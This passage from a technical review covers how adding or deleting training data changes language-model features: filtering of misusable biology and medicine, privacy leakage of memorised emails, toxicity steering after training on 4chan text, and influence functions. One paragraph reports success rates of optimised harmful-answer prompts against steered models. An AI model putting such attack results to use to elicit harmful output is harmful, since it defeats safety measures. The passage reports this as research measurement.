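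Some of the largest losses may also be weak evidence about grammar in general, because they tended to occur for phenomena that the models had barely learned. In those cases, deletion may only have shifted preferences about the artificial test sentences. The tests for the word "only" were an exception. The original models scored 82% on them, but deleting the indirect evidence lowered accuracy by 42 points more than the random deletion did. High accuracy can therefore depend on a small part of the training data.

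### When similar sentences do not help

Models don't always learn from sentences that a linguist would find useful as evidence. Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, tested this by adding sentences with invented words to 675,000 sentences from Wikipedia. Because the words appeared nowhere else, the experimenters knew exactly what evidence the model had about each one.

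Suppose that the test is whether a model prefers "the wug didn't see themselves" to "the wug didn't see itself", where "wug" stands for an invented plural noun. The added evidence had three levels:

- Direct evidence was the correct test sentence itself.
- Lexically indirect evidence had the same structure but different words, as in "the wug can reward themselves".
- Syntactically indirect evidence had a different structure too, as in "the wug loved their toy".

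Oba and colleagues trained small language models with up to 100 repetitions of each added sentence and tested seven grammatical phenomena. The models learned from direct evidence, though more efficiently for some phenomena than others. For certain phenomena, they failed to learn from sentences with the same structure but different words, even after many repetitions. Sentences with a different structure rarely helped.

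The difference in tasks could explain why this seems to contradict the results for deleted constructions. Misra and Mahowald's models had to extend patterns from thousands of sentences with familiar words, whereas Oba and colleagues' models had to learn a property of a single new word from the added sentences alone. December is at the opposite extreme from the new word, because its links to many seasonal words can replace its links to other months.

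The invented words were also artificial symbols with no familiar parts, and the models were small, so larger models might do better with more natural words. Even so, the result suggests that the presence of related examples isn't enough to predict that deleted knowledge will survive, because the training process must also be able to turn those examples into the missing knowledge.

### Removing a whole subject

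Grammatical rules and the order of the months leave traces throughout a language, but many facts do not. For example, a model can't work out which drug treats a particular infection from most text about gardening or football. Deleting a whole subject can therefore remove much more of what a model would learn than deleting one grammatical construction.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with language models of 6.9 billion parameters. They wanted the models to lack certain biological knowledge that could be misused but keep their other abilities. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, or 8.42% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. They repeated some of the remaining text so that the filtered models trained on the same number of tokens as an unfiltered one.

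Models trained on the filtered data did much worse on questions about the deleted subject, but their general abilities did not measurably decline. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately used a broad filter to avoid missing relevant documents. Many of the documents it removed were probably harmless, but they may have contained indirect evidence about the subject, so a narrower filter might not have worked as well.

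Filtering whole documents also leaves behind medical or biological sentences in documents about something else. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* deleted individual tokens instead. As a test case, it tried to remove knowledge of medicine while preserving neighbouring knowledge of biology. To label training data for the filter, the paper used a sparse autoencoder to find features related to medicine. It marked tokens that strongly activated at least two of these features, along with neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. A smaller model, trained on these labels, then classified the whole training set.

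Researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured their loss on medical text. For the largest model, replacing medical tokens with a placeholder produced a 7,000-fold compute slowdown, meaning that an unfiltered model could reach the same medical loss with about 1/7,000 of the training compute. Filtering documents produced only about a 30-fold slowdown.

A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to a much smaller increase in loss, because loss usually falls slowly as computation grows. A factor of 7,000 is just under 13 doublings, so if each doubling lowered the loss by 5%, for example, the filtered model's loss would be about twice the unfiltered model's. The slowdown was larger for larger models, because unfiltered models kept learning medicine as they grew, while filtered ones had little medical text to learn from.

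The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly reduced their knowledge of biology but had no noticeable effect on more distant subjects. When asked medical questions, they could still produce medical words but almost never used them correctly. One answer began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

### What slow relearning says about features

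A model that fails questions about a subject may lack the necessary features, or it may have them but not use them in its answers. Further training on the subject can help distinguish these cases, because a model with usable features should need less training to answer correctly. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models pretrained on filtered data regained the missing knowledge slowly. These models resisted more than ten times as much further training as models given other treatments after pretraining to suppress the knowledge.

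The experiments on medicine gave a similar result. The baseline was a model that had learned medicine before an unlearning method scrambled its activations on medical text. At the largest model size, the model trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as much training text as the baseline to recover normal performance on medical text. The model trained with token masking needed about 3 times as much, and the one trained with token replacement needed 13 times as much.

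Slow relearning is good evidence that the filtered models did not contain the whole subject in a hidden but usable form, but it does not identify which features were missing. A model might have all the general features it needs to understand medicine, such as those for causes, organs and quantities, and still need a lot of text to learn thousands of individual facts. Fast relearning would not prove that a model had learned the subject despite the filtering, since a model with good general features might learn a new subject quickly.

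The model trained with masked medical tokens needed less than a quarter as much text to relearn medicine as the one trained with placeholders. This would be expected if reading the masked tokens as context had helped the model represent them. But the gaps that placeholders leave in the text may also have made later learning harder for other reasons, so such results are hard to interpret.

Probes provide more direct evidence. Linear probes trained to separate medical tokens from other tokens were almost as accurate on the filtered models as on the unfiltered one, especially at larger sizes. But probes for separating text about neurology from text about infectious disease were much less accurate on the filtered models. The filtered models had kept a broad distinction between medicine and everything else but lost many distinctions within medicine.

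The experimenters suggest that the broad distinction may be between familiar and unfamiliar tokens, rather than between medicine and other subjects. The models could learn this entirely from the retained data, and it would be enough to guide refusals. After fine-tuning on examples of refusals, the model trained with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many other questions. But if several subjects were missing, the model might be unable to tell them apart.

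General features for handling information also seem to survive filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the deleted information when it was supplied in the prompt, even though they had not stored it during training. Comparing features inside the filtered and unfiltered models, for example with a crosscoder, would be a more direct test of whether these general features survive than any measure of relearning speed.

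### How deletion can expose other personal data

Deletion can also make a model reveal examples that remain in its training data. Earlier work found that removing easily identified images exposes others. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) extended this result to language models in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*. They inserted unique email addresses into Wikipedia text, fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on it, and gave the model 25,000 fixed prompts to see which addresses it produced.

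They then deleted those addresses, fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining data and repeated the prompts. The new model no longer produced the deleted addresses but produced others. The prompts stopped yielding addresses only after four rounds of deletion and retraining.

Because chance alone might have exposed some new addresses, Borkar and colleagues retrained five models on the unaltered data for comparison. The models trained after a deletion revealed more new addresses than these did in every trial, even when the deleted addresses were a random tenth of the total. The exposure in the email experiments therefore does not depend on deleting only the most strongly memorised examples. In the image experiments, by contrast, random deletion had barely changed the attack's success.

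Even before the deletion, the model had given the newly exposed addresses higher probabilities than addresses that no model ever produced. Borkar and colleagues conclude that the newly exposed addresses had been close to the threshold for extraction. They may have surfaced because the models always chose the most likely next token. If deletion removes the address that a prompt would otherwise produce, the next most likely one can take its place, even if the model represents it no more strongly than before. The published comparison gives the addresses' probabilities only under the original model, so it cannot rule this out.

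Whether a model can reproduce an email address can also depend on similar text in its training data. Some addresses became extractable only after the model had trained on later batches that did not contain them. Borkar and colleagues found 177 such cases, removed any text that shared a name with the addresses from the later batches, and trained again. After this, only 10 of the addresses were still extractable. An address such as john.mccarthy@gmail.com is unique, but other text about people named John can make a model more likely to complete it.

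Adding addresses can also expose existing ones. Models trained on ten times as many addresses output more than seven times as many of the original ones. This happened when the models sampled from several likely tokens, not when they always chose the most likely one, so it does not contradict the effect of deletion. Similar addresses can strengthen each other's patterns but also displace each other as the model's most likely answer.

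### How much structure the remaining data carry

The amount of data deleted poorly predicts whether a model will still learn a representation. Misra and Mahowald lowered accuracy by 23 points by deleting 0.02% of utterances, and deleting about another 5% at random lowered it only slightly more. Whether the model learns the representation depends on how much evidence for it remains in the data and whether the model can learn from that evidence.

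In Karkada and colleagues' experiment, the months recovered their circular order despite the deletion when the table included ten seasonal words, but not when it included the number words "one" to "seventeen" instead. The deletion was the same in both cases, but only the seasonal words carried information about the time of year. This suggests that a model trained on a real dataset would lose the circle only if a developer removed most of the dataset's seasonal language, not just sentences about months.

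The remaining evidence for a fact may be much narrower, but the OLMo 2 experiments still had to replace every document that mentioned either name to suppress the facts completely. For a subject such as medicine, the remaining evidence is often passages that the filter missed. When the experimenters randomly changed some of the filter's labels, even a small increase in the error rate made token filtering much less effective. They also cite GPT-2, which learned some basic French from short quotations in English documents.

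A stricter filter removes more of these traces, but it also removes text that helps the model learn related subjects. In the medical experiments, the strictest filters made performance worse on every kind of text. Deciding what to remove is easiest when the unwanted material consists of facts that other text does not imply. It is much harder for a general pattern, because the model may learn the pattern from sentences that never mention it.

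## What adding data does to the geometry of features

Adding data can teach a model a feature it lacked, but it can also change the direction of a feature it already had. This can affect steering, because a feature whose direction overlaps with others is hard to adjust without changing them too. In one experiment, language models trained on extra text from an abusive online forum produced more toxic text than models trained without it, but they were easier to steer away from toxicity.

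### Why feature directions overlap

A layer with four dimensions has room for only four directions at right angles to one another. If it encodes more features than that, some directions must overlap, which is called superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example with three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When only the first is active, with strength $t$, the projections onto the three directions are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$, so replacing negative values with zero recovers all three features exactly. When all three are equally active, their vectors cancel, and the result is the same as when none is active. Superposition therefore causes little error if the features are rarely active together.

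Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, define the entanglement of a feature with unit direction $v_i$ as the largest absolute cosine between that direction and any other:

$$E_i = \max_{j\neq i}|v_i^\top v_j|.$$

It is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies on the same line as one of them. A high value makes steering less precise. If two directions have a cosine of 0.8, adding a vector of length 10 along one also moves the activations by 8 along the other.

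The Welch bound is a lower limit on the largest overlap among $N$ directions in $M$ dimensions. It follows from the Gram matrix of the directions, whose entries are $v_i^\top v_j$:

1. Every diagonal entry is 1, so the eigenvalues sum to $N$.
2. At most $M$ eigenvalues are nonzero. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, which gives $N^2/M$.
3. The squared entries of the matrix have the same sum as the squared eigenvalues. Subtracting the $N$ diagonal entries leaves at least $N^2/M - N$ for the overlaps between different directions.
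4. There are $N(N-1)$ such entries, and the largest square is at least as large as the average.

This gives

$$\max_{i\neq j}|v_i^\top v_j| \ge \sqrt{\frac{N-M}{M(N-1)}}.$$

For 12 features in 4 dimensions, the squared overlaps sum to at least 24 over the 132 ordered pairs of different features. They therefore average at least 0.18, so the largest overlap has a size of at least about 0.43, the square root of that average. Some arrangements come close to this bound. For example, the twelve directions that have $1/\sqrt2$ in one coordinate, $\pm1/\sqrt2$ in a later one and zeros elsewhere overlap by at most 0.5.

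A single feature can have much lower entanglement than 0.43, but that leaves less room for the others. If one of the twelve has a dimension to itself, the other eleven share three dimensions, and their Welch bound rises to 0.52.

How often a feature appears in the training data seems to affect how much room it gets. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) finds that weakly represented features in toy models can overlap heavily, and suggests that the angle a feature occupies may shrink steadily as the feature becomes rarer. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), a network compressed natural text into 800 dimensions. A linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words adequately, while another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear one.

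Overlap can also be useful, because it can reflect real relationships between features. In the same study, the network arranged the months in order when it had few dimensions, but their directions became orthogonal when it had more. Roman numerals stayed in order even at the larger size. A fall in entanglement may therefore mean that the model separates unrelated features better, that it no longer groups related ones together, or both.

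### Adding examples of a rare sequence

Li and colleagues first tested how adding data affects a tiny transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Its training data came from three artificial sources that cycled through the same four symbols by different rules. Each source produced four distinct sequences, so the network had twelve features to represent in only four dimensions. The researchers made one source rarer than the others, varied how much data it contributed, and trained ten networks with different seeds on each dataset.

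When the rare source contributed little data, its features were highly entangled. As its share grew, their entanglement fell sharply and approached the other features' average of about 0.8. This experiment changes the data directly and retrains the model, so it is good evidence that adding examples can change the measured geometry.

The twelve features remained far more entangled than the Welch bound requires. This may be partly because Li and colleagues measured the features' directions with probes. When features overlap, the best direction for reading a feature can differ from the direction in which the network encodes it, so overlap between probes does not necessarily mean overlap between features. A network that has seen very few examples of a sequence may also not have learned to recognise it, in which case the extra data would create a feature rather than separate an existing one from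 its neighbours.

### Training on toxic text

The main experiment used Olmo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. Li and colleagues trained it from scratch on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the proportion of 4chan text from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models with different seeds for each proportion.

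To examine the representations, the researchers used 8,960 texts from ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements about demographic groups. They trained a probe on each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of a text. Average probe accuracy was higher with 25% 4chan text than with none ($p=0.0002$), but the gain was small, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 1.18, apparently in percentage points. The increase in the number of heads with especially high accuracy mattered more for steering, because the steering method acts only on the 30 best heads.

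Li and colleagues also found the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to the toxicity direction in each model. By their count, about 6 were toxic in the model trained on C4 alone and 11 in the model trained with 4chan text. This agrees with the probe result, but the lists also contain many unrelated word fragments, and the count depends on which tokens a reader considers toxic.

Without steering, models generally produced more toxic text as the proportion of 4chan text in their training data rose. With steering, toxicity fell as the proportion rose to 10%. Above 10%, it rose again but stayed below that of the steered model trained only on clean text. The table compares the clean model with the 10% model. An automatic rating service scored toxicity from 0 to 100, and the loss measures how badly the steered model predicts ordinary web text.

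| Steering | ToxiGen prompts: clean | ToxiGen prompts: 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts: clean | Real Toxicity Prompts: 10% 4chan | Loss: clean | Loss: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

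On the ToxiGen prompts, the 10% model with weak steering was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and the weak steering damaged predictions much less. The advantage was smaller on Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of unfinished sentences that tend to draw toxic continuations. There, medium steering of the 10% model (toxicity 14.3, loss 2.85) gave practically the same tradeoff as strong steering of the clean model (toxicity 13.3, loss 2.88).

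Strong steering raised the loss by 0.61 in the 10% model and by 0.28 in the clean one. If the 4chan text had only reduced the overlap between toxicity and other features, the same steering should have disturbed those other features less in the 10% model. The steering may have moved the 10% model's activations further, or the added data may have changed something besides overlap.

Other ways of reducing toxicity gave mixed results. After fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, the clean model scored 38.9 on ToxiGen prompts and the model with 15% 4chan text scored 26.9. With ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, the gap was less than two points. Li and colleagues also attacked strongly steered models with prompts optimised to produce harmful answers. The attack succeeded on 46% of 200 prompts for the clean model and 38.5% for the model with 10% 4chan text, a difference small enough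 to be due to chance.

### Other explanations for the toxic-data result

Adding 4chan text also increased the total amount of training text by up to 28%. Keeping the C4 text constant rules out a loss of clean data as an explanation, but extra training of any kind might improve a model's representations. Li and colleagues used MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to compare checkpoints trained on equal numbers of tokens. Accuracy ranged from 31.2% to 32.8%, so the 4chan text had little effect on general ability. They did not report an equal-token comparison for the probes or for steering.

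The forum also differs from C4 in more than toxicity. It contains slang, arguments, short replies and many references to the demographic groups in ToxiGen, any of which could help a model represent the test statements even if the posts were polite. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could add the same number of tokens from C4 in one arm and from a well-moderated forum on similar subjects in another. If probe accuracy rose only in the 4chan arm, toxicity would be a much more likely cause.

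The small $p$-value does not show whether the result would hold for new training runs. The published comparison uses the heads of one model trained on C4 alone and one trained with 25% 4chan text. Heads in the same model share a training run, so hundreds of heads are not a substitute for many runs. Each proportion also has only two seeds, so the best one may not be exactly 10%.

Li and colleagues say in their abstract that toxicity becomes less entangled as the proportion of toxic data increases, but they did not measure entanglement in Olmo-1B. Their evidence for this larger model is probe accuracy, nearby tokens and steering. Probe accuracy can rise without any change in overlap. Suppose toxic and harmless texts are equally common, and their averages along a direction differ by one standard deviation of normally distributed noise. The best threshold then classifies 69% of the texts correctly.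 If adding data doubles that difference without changing the noise or moving any direction, accuracy rises to 84%.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested this distinction in simulated activations, where they knew every feature's true direction. They measured the separation between two classes by a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared distance between the class averages divided by the total variance within the classes. This ratio correlated strongly (0.91) with how closely the difference between the class averages matched the target feature's true direction, and had almost no correlation (−0.01) with the largest overlap between features.

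In six real language models, the same ratio correlated at 0.76 with how well steering worked. The 4chan text may therefore have helped researchers find a more accurate toxicity direction without making toxicity overlap less with other features. Bhattarai and Alhanai's results are also correlations, so they do not prove that better separation causes better steering.

*Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) gives another reason to treat the measures separately. Across several model architectures, the most accurate probes for self-harm content were not the ones with the greatest geometric separation. Better recognition of a concept also does not always make it easier to control. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the models became steadily better at recognising toxic statements when asked, but steering worked best at 10%.

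### Later tests with harmful text

The closest later experiment varied when a model first encountered material derived from harmful text. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They gave three models only safe text for the first 0, 20 or 60% of training, then added harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger, along with examples of refusals. A fourth trained on safe text throughout. In one version of the experiment, they also inserted a special tag at random points in harmful passages.

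Before any fine-tuning, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary text generation, which supports the claim that removing all harmful material can make a model behave worse. Probes on the last layer also separated safe from harmful text better when the new material came earlier. The improvement was slight without the tags and larger with them. The tags act as labels, because a model that has to predict them benefits from representing whether a passage is harmful.

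Sam and colleagues did not repeat the 4chan experiment, because most of their harmful text was rewritten. Models that started on the new material earlier also saw more of it in total, so the probe results can't distinguish the effect of timing from that of quantity. Under ordinary generation, models that started on it after 20% or 60% of training were safer than those with the best separation.

In the filtering experiments, by contrast, models trained without certain biological text lacked dangerous knowledge and relearned it slowly. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that the results differ because the filters try to remove different things. On their account, being toxic or willing to answer harmful requests requires no precise knowledge, so a model can behave that way even after filtering and may need bad examples to learn what to avoid. A scientific fact is precise and comes from relatively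 few documents, which a filter can remove. In their tests, models from an earlier project that were trained on text filtered for harmful content did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models.

### How often a fact has to appear

If frequent features get more room, there may be a number of examples beyond which a model represents something in a simple form. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for such a threshold in factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital or between a musician and an instrument. They asked whether a single linear map could stand in for the model's computation:

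$$o \approx Ws + b,$$

where $s$ is the representation of the subject, such as Miles Davis, in a middle layer, and $o$ is the final representation from which the model produces the answer, "trumpet". They estimated $W$ and $b$ from eight examples of each relation. To test the map, they used it to edit a subject's representation and checked whether the answer changed as intended, for example from "trumpet" to "guitar". The proportion of successful edits is the relation's causality score.

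They then counted how often the subject and object of each fact appeared in the same training sequence. For the OLMo models, they did this at eight points in training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. The average count for a relation correlated at 0.82 with its causality score, more strongly than the count for subjects alone (0.66) or objects alone (0.59). Scores were consistently above 0.9 once the average count passed a threshold:

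| Model | Parameters | Approximate threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | 1,000 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | 4,000 |

The threshold held at any stage of training. Relations that passed it early were very likely to have a good linear map at the first checkpoint, which makes it less likely that the linear maps depend only on how long a model has trained. The smaller OLMo model needed more examples, but three models are too few to establish a trend with model size.

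Some relations below the threshold also had linear maps, and a model can know facts without a linear map. OLMo-7B correctly answered 84% of questions about which constellation a star belongs to, but only 44% of edits with the linear map succeeded. The names in these facts appeared together only about 21 times on average.

The relationship is strong enough to estimate roughly how often a name appears in the training data. Merullo and colleagues trained a predictor on OLMo-7B to do this, using the quality of the linear maps and the model's confidence and accuracy. Applied to GPT-J, it came within a factor of ten for 65% of names, compared with 42% for a predictor without the linear maps. Individual estimates could be far off. "Princess Diana" occurred 27,094 times, but the predictor estimated 5,826 when the question was about Prince William and 131 when it was about Prince Harry.

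These findings are correlational, because Merullo and colleagues studied existing training data without altering it. Relations that appear often also differ from rare ones in other ways. Countries and capitals appear in many kinds of text, have short and familiar names, and are connected to many facts about languages, currencies and cities. This is much less true of stars and constellations. Any of these differences could help a model learn a linear map, so adding 1,000 sentences about stars might not have the same effect.

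An intervention would start from a checkpoint where a relation is still below the threshold. One arm would add sentences that pair each star with its constellation, and a control arm would add equally many sentences that mention the same names separately. If only the first arm developed a linear map, co-occurrence would be the likely cause. Nadkarni and colleagues altered co-occurrences in this way for OLMo 2, but they measured how accurately the model answered, not the form of the representation.

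### When unfiltered data become better

Developers usually filter out toxic posts, along with other kinds of text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether filtering still helps when computation is plentiful. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. They trained models of several sizes on each version, often repeating the data many times, and compared the models' losses on three cleaner collections of text.

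The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better when trained on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample. At 330 million parameters and above, models trained on the unfiltered sample outperformed those trained on any of the five filtered versions after enough training steps. This crossover came earlier for larger models and later for larger samples. By extrapolation, training on the unfiltered archive of 240 trillion tokens would give better results than training on the output of one standard filter at about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times the paper's estimate for the largest training runs.

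The unfiltered sample also contains more text, while a model trained on a filtered version has to train repeatedly on the little that remains. The result therefore shows that the discarded text is useful when good text is scarce, but not that a model learns more from a low-quality document than from a new high-quality one.

Mohri and colleagues also added documents made of random strings, which did little lasting harm to larger models. Adding new documents with their words in random order eventually improved the 330-million-parameter model in every case except the most extreme one, in which the shuffled text was eight times the size of the original sample and the model was still improving when training stopped. Shuffling destroys the grammar but preserves which words occur together, and a large model can evidently learn from that.

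To explain this, they suggest that a large enough model may process bad data in components that do not interact with those for good data. They prove a version of the idea for a linear model whose matrix has rank $r$, meaning that it can use only $r$ independent directions. If each kind of text is a separate task with inputs orthogonal to those of the others, the lowest possible error is

$$\sum_{j>r}\sigma_j^2 + \text{noise},$$

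where $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\dots$ are the strengths of the patterns to be learned, from strongest to weakest. A small model has to leave out the weaker patterns. Once $r$ is at least the number of tasks, the sum is zero and the extra tasks cost nothing.

The proof assumes that good and bad text are perfectly separable at the input, but real web pages are not. The experiments measured only losses and benchmark scores, so they don't show whether large transformers represent the two kinds of text separately. Training on shuffled documents improved predictions of normal text, which suggests that models use at least some features for both. A larger model has more dimensions, but it may also learn more features, so its features do not necessarily overlap less. To find out, researchers would have to compare the features of models of several sizes trained on filtered and unfiltered data.

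## How to predict which examples will shift a representation

Retraining shows what a set of examples contributed, but researchers must first choose the set. Testing each example in a dataset of a million would take a million retraining runs. Influence functions estimate the results of those runs from a single trained model. Researchers usually apply them to the loss on a test question, but they can apply the same calculation to a feature inside the model.

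### From leaving one example out to a formula

Training lowers a weighted sum of losses, $L(\theta)=\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$, and deleting example $k$ lowers its weight $w_k$ from 1 to 0. An influence function measures how the trained parameters $\theta$ respond to a tiny change in $w_k$, then extrapolates linearly to full deletion.

1. At the minimum $\theta^*$ the gradient is zero, so $\sum_i w_i\nabla\ell_i(\theta^*)=0$.
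2. If $w_k$ changes slightly, the minimum moves so that the gradient stays zero. Differentiating with respect to $w_k$ gives
$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{dw_k}+g_k=0.$$
Here $g_k=\nabla\ell_k(\theta^*)$ is the gradient of the example's own loss. The Hessian $H=\sum_i w_i\nabla^2\ell_i(\theta^*)$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the total loss curves in each direction.
3. Solving for the response gives $d\theta^*/dw_k=-H^{-1}g_k$.
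4. Deletion changes $w_k$ by $-1$, so the weights move by approximately $H^{-1}g_k$.
5. By the chain rule, any quantity $m(\theta)$ that varies smoothly with the weights changes by
$$m(\theta_{-k})-m(\theta^*)\approx\nabla m(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}g_k,$$
where $\theta_{-k}$ stands for the weights after retraining without example $k$.

The formula can be checked by hand on the mean of a list of numbers, which is the value of $\theta$ that minimises the sum of the losses $\tfrac12(\theta-x_i)^2$. The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 4. The gradient for the number 10 is $4-10=-6$, and each number adds 1 to the curvature, so $H=4$. The formula therefore predicts that deleting 10 moves the mean by $-6/4=-1.5$, from 4 to 2.5, but the actual mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

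The estimate falls short because it uses the curvature of all four numbers, although only three remain after deletion. Dividing by 3 gives the true change, $-2$. For a list of $n$ numbers, the estimate is $(n-1)/n$ of the true change, so with 1,000 numbers the error is 0.1%.

### Assumptions that neural networks break

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that there is only one. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), which brought the method to machine learning, states the second condition as strict convexity, meaning the loss is shaped like a bowl. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) adds that the Hessian must be positive definite, meaning the loss curves upwards in every direction.

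Neural networks do not meet these conditions. According to *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023), training usually ends near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. The paper proves that the formula still describes, locally, how that point moves when an example's weight changes. But a retrained network may not end up at the same point.

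Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured why the estimates differ from retraining. Three causes accounted for most of the difference:

- **Starting point.** The formula describes small movements away from the trained weights. Retraining from scratch may reach a different solution.
- **Damping.** To make the Hessian invertible, researchers add a constant $\lambda$ to its diagonal. This has the same effect as penalising the new weights for moving away from the old ones.
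- **Unfinished training.** Most networks stop training before they reach a minimum. Much of the change after retraining can then come from the extra training and have nothing to do with the deleted example.

The errors from the straight-line extrapolation and from solving the equations approximately were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Bae and colleagues therefore conclude that influence functions accurately estimate something different, namely what would happen if training made the model worse on one example while keeping its weights and other predictions close to what they are now.

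In the original test on a convolutional network, a common type of image classifier, the researchers deleted an example and continued training from the trained weights for 30,000 steps, which is closer to this question than to retraining from scratch. An estimate made from the finished model works poorly for features that build up over a whole training run, such as the XOR feature in Dolgova and colleagues' construction. It works better for fine-tuning, because fine-tuned models usually stay close to their starting point.

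The effect of one example is also hard to predict because it is often smaller than the random difference between two training runs on the same data. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that averaging estimates over several trained models can also reduce the error from assuming a fixed starting point.

Unrolled differentiation follows the effect of an example's weight through every training step. It takes more compute than influence functions but tends to be more accurate. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate its result after long enough training, even if the loss is not convex. This may explain why influence functions are useful for networks that don't meet the assumptions of the original derivation.

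### Why the effect of a group is not a sum

The formula is linear, so its estimate for a group of examples is the sum of the estimates for each example, but the true effects do not add up this way. The numbers 1, 2, 3, 10 and 10 have a mean of 5.2. Deleting one 10 lowers the mean by only 1.2, to 4, because the other 10 still raises it. Deleting both lowers it by 3.2, to 2, which is more than twice the drop from deleting one. The formula predicts a drop of 0.96 for each and 1.92 for both.

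Addition has the opposite problem, because each near-duplicate added has less effect than the one before. Adding a 10 to the numbers 1, 2 and 3 raises their mean by 2, and adding a second 10 raises it by only 1.2. Testing near-duplicates one at a time will therefore underestimate the effect of deleting them all and overestimate the effect of adding them all.

The sum of individual influence estimates can still rank groups correctly. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) deleted 1,700 groups from each of five datasets, with up to a quarter of the training data in a group, and retrained a logistic regression model each time. The estimates were often much too small, but their rank correlation with the true effects was between 0.89 and 0.99. Koh and colleagues also constructed cases where this agreement fails, and it may not carry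 over to neural networks, which lack logistic regression's bowl-shaped loss.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for pairs of examples. If $\delta_i=H^{-1}g_i$ is the estimated shift in the weights from deleting example $i$, their estimate for a group $S$ is

$$\sum_{i\in S}\nabla m^\top\delta_i+\tfrac12\sum_{i,j\in S}\delta_i^\top H_m\,\delta_j,$$

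where $H_m$ is the Hessian of the target quantity $m$. When $m$ is a loss, the second sum is typically positive for similar examples with the same label and negative for similar examples with different labels.

The tests compared the new estimate with the ordinary sum on groups of similar examples, using six combinations of dataset and model, with models up to a small image network. For the harder combinations, the ordinary sum had almost no correlation with the effect of retraining. The new estimate had a higher correlation in all six, by up to 0.67.

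The interaction term also helped in choosing data to add. Heo and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B on 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples, selected in different ways. Across seven tasks, the model's average score was 57.3 when trained on the examples with the highest individual influence, 63.0 on a random selection and 66.9 on examples chosen with the interaction term. Choosing by individual influence probably did worse than random selection because it picked many similar examples.

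The correction does not fix the error in the example of the two tens. The target there is the mean itself, which has no curvature, so the second sum is zero. The error comes from the estimated shift in the weights, which Heo and colleagues do not correct. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) does correct that shift, but its estimates were unstable in Heo and colleagues' experiments.

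### Choosing a feature as the target

Nothing in the derivation requires $m$ to be a loss. To predict how strongly a retrained classifier will represent spots in an image $x$, an experimenter can choose

$$m(\theta)=v^\top\phi_\theta(x),$$

where $v$ is the direction of the spots feature and $\phi_\theta(x)$ is the representation computed with weights $\theta$. The formula then ranks training images by how much deleting each one would raise or lower the projection. Averaging $m$ over many images gives a target that depends less on any one of them.

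The direction $v$ stays fixed while the model changes. If retraining rotates the whole representation, the projection onto $v$ can fall even though the new model has an equally strong spots feature along a different direction. This is another reason such predictions suit fine-tuning better than training from scratch.

Training data can also be traced to other internal targets. Chen and colleagues traced training text to attention heads, and *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimates how training examples change the coefficient that links a sparse-autoencoder feature to refusal. One feature, which responded to requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups, became more closely associated with refusal, especially after training on refusals of harmful requests. Those examples changed the feature's activation about as much as examples of harmless compliance did, but they raised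 the probability of refusal more. Two sets of examples can therefore have similar effects on a feature's activation but different effects on its link to behaviour.

### From the full formula to a projection

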